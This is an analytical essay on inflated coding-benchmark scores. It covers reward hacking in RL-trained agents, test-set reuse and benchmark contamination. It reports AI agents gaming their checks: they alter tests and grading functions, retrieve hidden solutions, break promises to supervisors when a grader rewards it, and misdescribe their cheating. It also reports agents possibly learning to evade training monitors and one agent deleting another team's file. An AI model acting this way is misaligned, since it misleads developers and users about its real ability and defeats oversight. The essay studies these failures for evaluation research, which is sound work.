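Here α describes how quickly quality improves at the start, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. For choosing among n answers, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. If β were a quarter of α, for example, the peak would come at about 150 answers. Choosing from more would still raise the proxy score but would lower the true quality of the chosen answer.

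Larger proxy models, and more data to train them, delayed or reduced the damage. A test suite has different weaknesses from a learned reward model, so the exact curves may not apply to code. In either case, a developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell when actual performance has passed its peak.

### Training with a behaviour monitor

*The Verification Horizon* describes a clear case of a coding agent learning to pass the checks without doing the task. The Qwen team trained Qwen-Turbo on repository tasks in sandboxes. Before training, the team removed later changes from the project histories, since these might include the fix, and cut off internet access on tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then looked for suspicious behaviour in the model's rollouts on the training tasks. Overall, 60.0% of rollouts passed.

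| Behaviour | Share of all rollouts | Pass rate of these rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for a fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Altering the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

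The team concludes that the clean-up reduced the benefit of several known shortcuts, but that retrieving the solution still helped. However, the table pools easy and hard tasks. If agents mostly alter tests on tasks where an ordinary attempt passes 10% of the time, a pass rate of 47.3% is a large advantage, and training would reinforce altering tests because GRPO compares rollouts on the same task.

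The team then added a monitor to the training. It works in a cycle:

1. The training system records each rollout's commands, network access, opened and edited files, and final patch.
2. The monitor compares the record with a list of risky patterns, such as viewing the original fix.
3. A match triggers a penalty on the tokens involved, which reduces the reward for the shortcut.
4. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of rollouts, mainly ones that passed or triggered the monitor, and looks for new kinds of shortcut.
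5. The team adds recurring ones to the list before training continues.

The team evaluated models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. It called a pass clean if the rollout didn't trigger the monitor. Clean passes and shortcut passes add up to the ordinary benchmark score. Each cell gives the percentage for training without the monitor, then with it.

| Benchmark | Passes by shortcut | Clean passes | All passes |
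|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.4 → 0.7 | 36.5 → 65.0 | 77.8 → 65.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.8 → 0.8 | 50.7 → 66.3 | 74.5 → 67.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.6 → 0.1 | 33.4 → 50.3 | 54.0 → 50.4 |
| Average | 28.6 → 0.6 | 40.2 → 60.5 | 68.8 → 61.1 |

On average, monitoring cut passes by shortcut from 28.57% to 0.56% and raised clean passes from 40.22% to 60.53%. The ordinary score, which counts both, fell from about 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked the unmonitored model, which took far more shortcuts. The unmonitored model's clean score also dropped sharply late in training, while its ordinary score could stay high.

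The 20-point rise in clean passes may not mean that monitoring made the model better at programming. The clean score counts every pass by shortcut as a failure, even on tasks the model could have solved properly. Of the unmonitored model's attempts, 37.76% triggered the monitor. If the model could have solved 54% of those without shortcuts, its clean score would have matched the monitored model's. That is plausible, because it passed 65% of the attempts that didn't trigger the monitor, although those may have been on easier tasks. There is therefore stronger evidence that monitoring changed how the model passes than that it improved the model's skill.

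### What an independent check would need

The same monitor was used to train the model and to measure the results. Penalizing a model for triggering the monitor can teach it to give up shortcuts or to take ones that aren't on the list, and either would lower the measured rate. The true rate after training could therefore be higher than 0.56%. A model that had only learned to hide its shortcuts would probably have kept its ordinary score of 68.8%, so the fall in that score suggests that many shortcuts did disappear, though it doesn't show how many remain.

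An independent check needs evidence that was not used in training. The most direct check would run both models in sandboxes that contain no copy of the fix and give the models no way to obtain one or to access the grading files. A difference in scores there would reflect skill much better. People could also review passing rollouts from both models without knowing which model produced them.

Evaluators can also design tasks that make shortcuts easier to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to Terminal-Bench tasks whose use a program can reliably detect, without a person or language model as judge. This measures how often agents use the planted shortcuts, but agents may still find others. NIST describes another approach by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who made impossible versions of common benchmarks. Since no honest solution can pass these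 versions, any pass is a sign of a shortcut. Some leading models took shortcuts in most cases, and more capable models generally took them more often.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to detect cheating. In experiments at Britain's AI Security Institute, models did not consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some described the attempts as permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

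### Small experiments with a known answer

A small experiment with Qwen3-4B included a separate check of the kind the Qwen team's study lacked. The experimenters used GRPO to train the model on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode, and deliberately left a flaw that let an answer replace the function that graded it. The prompt named the function but didn't mention the flaw. A complete set of trusted tests, which the model couldn't change, showed whether each program worked.

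Before training, the model exploited the flaw or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. It discovered the shortcut within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, about 79% of its answers to the evaluation problems passed only because of the shortcut. Another 14% were correct but still replaced the grading function. Models trained on the same problems without the flaw took the shortcut about 0% of the time, so the difference came from training with a verifier that rewarded the shortcut.

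The experimenters then tried two remedies. One subtracted a penalty from the reward when a monitor flagged an answer, and the other left flagged answers out of the update. When the trusted tests served as the monitor, the penalty kept the shortcut at about 0%, and leaving answers out held it to 0.9%. Leaving an answer out removes the reward for the shortcut but doesn't discourage related behaviour, such as replacing the grading function in a correct answer, which kept becoming more common.

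Less accurate monitors gave inconsistent results. When the experimenters made the trusted monitor wrong 10% of the time and used it for penalties, the shortcut took hold in one of three runs, for an average rate of 15%. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, kept the rate at 0% when it triggered penalties, even though it was right only about 80% of the time during training. Each version had only three runs, so chance may explain part of this difference. In runs where the shortcut took hold, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from the start to the end of training. The models may have been learning to evade the monitors, but there were too few runs to be sure. The same possibility is the main reason to doubt the Qwen team's 0.56%.

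Other researchers had trouble producing any reward hacking. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw in their verifiers. The group tried many forms of reinforcement learning, mainly on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models. The models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of reward hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of the rise in the hacking measure came from genuine but faulty attempts at the task that passed weak tests.

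The number of different flaws may explain the contrast. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the same shortcut worked on every problem, so every success strengthened the same behaviour. The flaws in EleutherAI's experiment required different exploits, some quite hard to find, so a success on one problem helped less on the next. The two experiments also differed in their prompts, problems and model sizes, and neither tested this explanation directly.

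The examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning also matter. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both the problem file and the test file, so it can pass by changing either one. The reward depends on the test. A separate program checks the arithmetic against the original problem, but this true score is not used in training.

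Of eight models, only two learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The other six mostly got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then trained the resistant models to imitate solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before repeating the reinforcement learning. All 15,599 solutions they kept had passed the test, but about 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. Several models now began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, ended with cheating rates above 96%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero.

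Khalifa and colleagues separated the effect of bad examples from the amount of training data by using 2,000 examples each time and changing only the proportion that showed cheating. With 5% bad examples, Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19%. With 10% or 20%, it reached roughly 45 to 52%. The examples also seem to influence which shortcut a model takes. After imitation and reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model almost always altered the test, whereas a 3-billion-parameter model trained only with reinforcement learning changed the problem instead.

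Keeping only the rollouts that pass the tests is common, but it can't remove successful shortcuts, because they pass by definition. Pan and colleagues selected their terminal rollouts this way, and Chen and colleagues did the same with their repository rollouts. Their results don't show that shortcuts caused the gains, but a filter based on the same tests wouldn't have caught any. Catching them would require checking the rollouts themselves or using tests that the agent couldn't reach.

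### Following what the grader rewards

A model can learn one particular trick without learning to pursue a high score in general. It can also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking. Their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

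The difficulty is that a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as the two want the same thing. The researchers therefore created a conflict:

1. They generated thousands of documents describing a world in which the grader rewards one style of code, such as double quotation marks, and users prefer the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
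3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used double quotation marks.

If R₁ is the rate in the copy that learned that the grader wants double quotation marks, and R₂ is the rate in the other copy, the measure is

gap = log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂))

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's taste over users' taste. The two must conflict, because if the model learned only about the grader's taste, it might reasonably treat that as evidence of what users like. Using odds rather than percentages keeps the measure from shrinking when a style is already very common or very rare.

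Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law in turn. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew in all three pairings. The gap between the two sides changed much less in pairings without the grader, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to anything in the documents. The grader's advantage clearly grew on short Python tasks, for instance, but results were mixed on a set of longer agent tasks.

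Another test was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to complete its task. The documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task while leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
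|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The documents made the early version more honest overall, whichever preference they attributed to the grader, probably because they mention promises so often. This makes the individual percentages hard to interpret, but it affects the difference between the two columns less because both sets of documents discuss honesty.

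The method also identified models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks until they passed by altering the test files. On short Python tasks, the grader's preference shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's choice of style by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so these models had apparently learned something broader than how to alter them.

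Such a model's benchmark score depends partly on what it expects the benchmark to check. It may work carefully only on what it expects the tests to cover, so its score would be a poor guide to its work for a user. However, the evidence that reward-seeking increases during training comes from only one run, and mostly from short tasks. Reward-seeking may also be weaker in released models, which usually go through safety training too.

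### Shortcuts in current models

Closing off a shortcut doesn't stop agents from looking for it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen repository problems in an environment that couldn't leak the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find them, first in the project's history and then through increasingly specialised searches. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, as the simple model of training would predict. They couldn't raise the score in this environment, but some might have in a less secure one.

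Some models cheat far more often than others. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which runs agents through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat. The company keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. Rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the launch.

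| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the highest and lowest rates is meaningful, but small differences are not. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan's rates also can't be compared directly with the Qwen team's, because Gray Swan's definition covers more than passing tests by a shortcut. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, as Faisal notes.

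### Training or the test setting

Gui argues that models learn this behaviour in training environments that leak the answers. The Qwen3-4B experiment shows that training can have this effect, because the same model on the same problems took the shortcut only when its verifier rewarded it. The o3 results suggest that something similar happens in a large commercial training run. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI attributes much of the variation in cheating to how developers train their models, including alignment training, and not just to capability. The fall from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 fits this view, although the two models may differ in many ways.

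But Gui's experiment can't establish where the behaviour came from, because it tests models that have already been trained. An agent stuck on a hard problem might search everything within reach even if no training environment had ever leaked an answer. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to train one copy of a model in environments that leak answers and another in environments that don't, then test both in Gui's environment.

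The setting can also change how often agents cheat, even when the model's weights stay fixed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and 34% still cheated when the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

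EleutherAI varied both training and setting in one experiment. After its reinforcement learning runs failed, it fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. The table shows roughly how many of the new exploits the models found.

| Fine-tuned model | Prompt asks for exploits | Prompt doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 35% | 25% |

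The two models were about equally able to find exploits, so the difference in the last column reflects how inclined they were to use them. The request made a difference of at least 30 points for Qwen, while GPT-OSS used exploits with little encouragement. Training and setting therefore both help explain the behavior. Training, including whatever the models learned before this experiment, affects how readily a model takes a shortcut, and the setting affects whether it does so on a given task.

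Two models in the same test face the same setting, so most of the difference between their cheating rates probably comes from training. A low rate in one test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in other settings. The agents in Vaid's experiments rarely cheated when they worked alone, but most did after seeing a single accepted cheat. These agents were also more likely to cheat later. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

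## The statistics of reusing one test set

A benchmark score can be too high just because developers use scores on that benchmark to decide which version of a model to keep or what to try next. This can happen even if the model takes no shortcuts, never trains on the test tasks and never sees an answer.

### Choosing the highest score

A model's true pass rate p is the share of tasks it would solve if there were an unlimited supply of tasks like those in the benchmark. On n of these tasks, its score varies around p with a standard error of

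√(p(1 − p)/n)

At a true pass rate of 70%, the standard error is 2.0 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 4.9 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some of this error comes from which tasks are in the benchmark, and some from random variation between runs. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the second part.

Suppose a developer scores 20 versions, all with a true pass rate of 70% and with independent errors, and reports the highest score. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The reported score will therefore average about 73.8% on a benchmark of 500 tasks and 79.1% on one of 89 tasks, although the winner is no better than the others.

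| Equally good versions | Standard errors too high | Points too high, 500 tasks | Points too high, 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 | 12.2 |

The scores of real versions are rarely independent. Two versions of one agent mostly solve and fail the same tasks, so a benchmark that happens to be easy for one raises both scores without favoring either version. If the results of every pair of versions have correlation ρ, the figures in the table shrink to √(1 − ρ) times their size.

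Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this similarity for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object categories. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. This is a correlation of roughly 0.6. With the same correlation, the best of 20 coding agents would score 2.4 points too high on 500 tasks and 5.7 points too high on 89.

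When versions differ in quality, choosing the highest score still tends to pick a good one, but it is a mistake to report that score as an estimate of how the winner will do on new tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a correction in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. After the search, they freeze a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly split a separate pool of tasks in two. For each split, they use one part to weight the candidates by score and the other to measure the result, and then they average over the splits. In their experiments on the question set MMLU-Pro, reporting the winner's score could change the conclusion about whether a tuned system beat the default one.

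### Versions that depend on earlier scores

If a developer fixes all k models before seeing any scores, reusing the test set does limited harm. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard guarantee. The chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting that chance to 5% and solving for ε gives a worst error of

√(ln(40k)/(2n))

On 500 tasks, the error is 8.2 points for 20 models and 10.3 points for 1,000. Fifty times as many models add only about two points because the error grows like √(log k/n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of tasks.

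The guarantee fails when a developer reads one score before building the next model, because the next model then depends on the test set. This is called adaptive reuse. A developer might try one change after seeing 70.2% and a different one after seeing 70.4%. A test with n tasks has n + 1 possible scores, so, as Mania and colleagues point out, k rounds can lead to as many as (n + 1)^(k−1) different models. A guarantee has to cover all of them. Replacing k with that number turns the logarithm into about k·log n, so the worst error grows like √(k/n), ignoring the log n.

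An error that large is possible in practice. Blum and Hardt describe how someone who knows nothing about the subject can get a high score on a test of n yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit k lists of random answers. Each scores about 50%, some slightly more and some slightly less.
2. Discard the lists that scored below 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the remaining lists.
4. Submit the majority answers.

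A random list that scores 52% on 500 questions has only ten more right answers than expected. But every list that survives step 2 leans slightly towards the hidden answers, and the majority vote adds up these small leanings while the random errors largely cancel. About k/2 lists survive, and each is right on a given question with a probability of about 0.5 + 0.4/√n. The majority is then right with a probability of about

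Φ(0.56 √(k/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For small k, this exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n). On new questions, the method is still right only half the time.

| Random submissions, 500 questions | Best single list | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54% | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 56% | 60% | 50% |
| 500 | 57% | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 79% | 50% |

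The second column shows ordinary selection, which soon levels off. The third shows adaptive overfitting, in which past scores determine what the next submission contains, though only the final submission has to depend on them. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The final submission scored far better than chance on those 4,000 labels but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

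### Publishing fewer scores

The attack needs a score for every submission. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, withholds most of them:

1. The organiser scores each new submission privately.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than a margin η, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old best score.

Scores run from 0 to 1, so the best score can rise only about 1/η times. A record of when it rose, and to what value, contains everything the participant has learned from the test set. Such a record is short, which limits how many different models the participant could have been led to submit. The error in the best score is then at most of the order of

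η + √(log(kn)/(ηn))

Widening the margin η increases the first term and reduces the second. The two are equal when η is (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so the total error is also of that order. This error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, even if every submission depends on all the earlier feedback. The guarantee covers the best score so far, since participants never learn the others.

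In the majority-vote experiment, the Ladder kept the error within the range expected from chance. Each random list that raised the best score made the next improvement harder, and the feedback soon stopped. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The ranking hardly changed, though little overfitting had occurred in that competition.

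The bound is much less reassuring for a coding benchmark. For k = 1,000 submissions on n = 500 tasks, (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) is 0.30, or 30 percentage points, before any constant factor. The bound grows slowly with the number of submissions, but it is too large to guarantee an accurate score on a test this small.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes an attack that works against the Ladder. The attacker already knows the answers to some easy questions and uses them to make later submissions keep beating the previous best, so the Ladder keeps releasing scores. Hardt adds random noise to counter this, which improves the bound to about n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithms. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the attack. On 500 tasks that is about 13 percentage points, which would hide most of the improvements a developer is looking for.

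Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, attacked the Ladder on a simulated dataset of 120 samples, about a third of which determined the public score. None of the 1,000 input variables had any connection to the outcome. The attack added one variable at a time, choosing the one that had last improved the published score. After ten rounds, the public error had fallen to about 0.4, on a scale where 1 is no better than always predicting the average. Terminal-Bench, with 89 tasks, is closer in size to this test set than to the large ones for which the Ladder works well.

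*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes another way to protect a test set, called the reusable holdout. The analyst can use a training set freely but can reach the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout, which compares each model's accuracy on the two sets. If the accuracies differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out accuracy with some noise added. It stops answering after it has done this a fixed number of times. The number of questions it can safely answer can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as only a limited number of them reveal overfitting. In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues built classifiers from 10,000 random variables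 unrelated to the labels. An ordinary held-out set of 10,000 examples gave an accuracy of over 63%, while Thresholdout's estimates stayed close to the true 50%. The method requires training and test examples from the same source, which many agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, don't have.

### Little overfitting in image classification

If researchers overfitted test sets as badly as the theory allows, the most popular benchmarks would have become useless years ago. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had competed on for almost a decade. They repeated the original procedures for collecting and labelling images to build new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then ran old and new models on the original and new test sets.

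| Benchmark and model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

Every model lost accuracy, but the newest models lost the least and the ranking barely changed. This pattern doesn't fit adaptive overfitting, which should have hurt the newest models most because they came after the most tuning on the old test. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

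Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To test this, they built two other ImageNet test sets from images that more people had agreed on. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 12 points lower on the main new set, 3 points lower on one of the other two, and 2 points higher on the other. Small choices in how to select images can therefore account for the whole drop.

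This is strong evidence that the progress was real, but it doesn't rule out adaptive overfitting. As Recht and colleagues note, reuse might have inflated every model's score on the original test by about the same number of points. A harder test also tends to lower high scores less than middling ones, which could hide a small extra drop in the newest models' scores.

### From human researchers to automated search

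The size of these benchmarks partly explains the reassuring result. The original ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so at an accuracy of 75% the standard error is 0.2 points. Even the best of 1,000 equally good, independent models would score only 0.6 points too high, which is hard to notice beside a drop of 11 points. The replication therefore doesn't justify ignoring selection on a benchmark with 89 tasks, where the standard error is about 25 times as large.

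Another reason is that the models being tested are often similar to each other, which should be true of much automated work. Mania and colleagues ran an automated search over neural network designs for CIFAR-10 and found that pairs of models from the search agreed on about 97.5% of images. Checkpoints from one training run, or harnesses that differ by one edit, are probably similar too. A search that deliberately keeps very different candidates has less of this protection.

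Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, also proved that the majority-vote attack becomes much weaker when each question has many possible answers. Their best attack on ImageNet gained only about 3 points from 5,000 submissions. A coding task has far more possible answers than ImageNet has categories, and random code almost never passes. But Feldman and colleagues strengthened their attack by using a good model to narrow each image down to its two most likely categories. A search program with two plausible patches for every task can similarly use overall scores to work out which one to submit for each.

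Blum and Hardt suggest that human researchers may follow the Ladder without knowing it if they use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one. Many automated searches use far more information. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, agents read the logs of benchmark attempts.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether automated research needs the full validation score. They had Claude Opus agents develop models on eight datasets, including ones for image classification and language modelling. After each attempt, the agent saw either the score or only whether the attempt had beaten the best so far. The agents did as well or better with this single bit of feedback.

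Another experiment tested whether the successful strategies were simple. A second agent summarised the winning approach in at most 32 or 64 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data. The fresh agent largely succeeded with 32 tokens. A strategy that fits into 32 tokens can't contain much information about individual test examples, so it is unlikely to have overfitted to them.

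The same agents did overfit when the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Fresh agents working from short summaries couldn't reproduce these extra gains. Overfitting therefore depends heavily on the agent's instructions and access to the data, and automation alone doesn't cause it.

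These results also come from large validation sets of at least 5,000 examples each. Bertran and colleagues' guarantee for the one-bit method allows an error of up to 4.7 points on 5,000 examples, given 50 attempts and up to seven improvements. The same formula gives about 15 points on 500 tasks and about 35 points on 89 tasks.

In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent overfit a small set of results from six models. It was looking for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from just 32 of them, and it tried 34 methods. The average error on the six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

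Other searches have produced real gains. In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026), an automated search improved agents step by step, and their scores on held-out tasks rose at every step the researchers checked. In one run on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, the score on 900 held-out problems rose from 69% to 86%. This rules out overfitting that makes later versions worse on new tasks. The scores that guided the search could still have been too high, even though the agents improved.

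The risk depends more on how much information the scores contain than on whether a person or a program reads them. An overall score on 500 tasks has 501 possible values, so it carries at most 9 bits of information. Separate pass-or-fail results for each task carry up to 500 bits. In the yes-or-no example, a single submission with separate results would reveal every answer. A failed patch reveals much less, because it rules out only one of many possible programs, but the search can still use the failure to choose which tasks to work on.

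Reinforcement learning on the test tasks uses a huge number of separate verdicts, and limiting the number of published scores doesn't protect against it. If the developer trains on other tasks and uses the benchmark only to choose a checkpoint, the inflation of the best score depends on the number of checkpoints and how similar they are, not on the number of verdicts during training. With 20 equally good checkpoints and a correlation of 0.9 between their results, the best score on 89 tasks would still be about 2.9 points too high.

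## Benchmark content in the training data

Repeated use of a test set can inflate scores even if no model has seen the answers. Many models have seen them, because benchmark tasks often come from public websites that developers also use for training data. Contamination, which Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) call benchleaking in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, means that the training data contain a benchmark's own tasks, answers or hidden tests. Benchmark-targeted training, which they call benchmaxxing, uses tasks that resemble the benchmark but leaves out the test items themselves. For example, training on the human fix for django-11099, a SWE-bench task, is contamination, whereas training on thousands of other GitHub issues with the same layout and kind of tests is benchmark-targeted training.

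Both can raise a score by the same amount, so researchers have to look at what the model writes or change the tasks.

| Observation | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes out a test item that isn't in its prompt | Contamination | Very little, if the item is long and the match exact |
| The model states a requirement found only in the hidden tests | Contamination | The requirement is a common convention |
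| The score falls when someone alters the tasks | Either practice | The altered tasks are harder |
| The model reasons about a grader that doesn't exist | Benchmark-targeted training | Training against graders of any kind |

The absence of such signs doesn't clear a model, which may know a test item without producing it for a particular prompt.

### Remembering what the task leaves out

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. The 500 that remained became the Verified subset. OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered the 138 Verified tasks that o3 often failed over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they still found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one implementation, as with the pylint tests that import `get_annotation`. Another 18.8% had tests for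 behaviour that the description doesn't mention. One of these tasks came from a pull request that fixed three issues in SymPy, a mathematics library. Its description covers only one of the issues, but its tests cover all three.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where faults are likely to be most common. That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If all of them were impossible to solve from the description, a model with no prior knowledge of the benchmark could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. This ceiling is approximate because OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a lucky guess can sometimes pass an unfair test.

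A model that remembers the real fix can pass tests for details that the task description doesn't spell out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django's public release notes mention the parameter, so deleting every copy of SWE-bench from the training data could still leave this hint in.

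Suppose two equally skilled models each solve 400 of the 418 tasks without known faults, and neither can solve the 82 faulty tasks without remembering them from training. If one model remembers the unstated requirements of 31 faulty tasks, it scores 86.2% and the other scores 80.0%. Many readers would take that difference for a real advance in programming. Unfair tests and contamination therefore do more damage together than separately. The tests reject legitimate solutions, but a model that remembers the unstated requirements can still pass, so near the maximum achievable score the benchmark increasingly ranks models by what they remember.

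To see how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much new information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer.

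All three models reproduced the fix or the exact task text for at least some tasks. Given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 wrote the exact condition that the developers had added to Django's login code. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method behind a change to the astronomy library Astropy and quoted a code comment word for word. OpenAI published examples but no count of how many tasks each model remembered. The audit is therefore good evidence that contamination affects several developers' models, but it is little help in estimating how many points contamination adds to any one score. Also, a model that can recite a fix after persistent questioning may not use it in ordinary work, although GPT-5.2 clearly did with `edit_only`.

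### The replacement benchmark

In February, OpenAI advised developers to report results on SWE-bench Pro instead. The same kind of questioning had revealed fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro, and no model had produced a complete fix word for word. The best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported the results of an audit of Pro and withdrew the recommendation.

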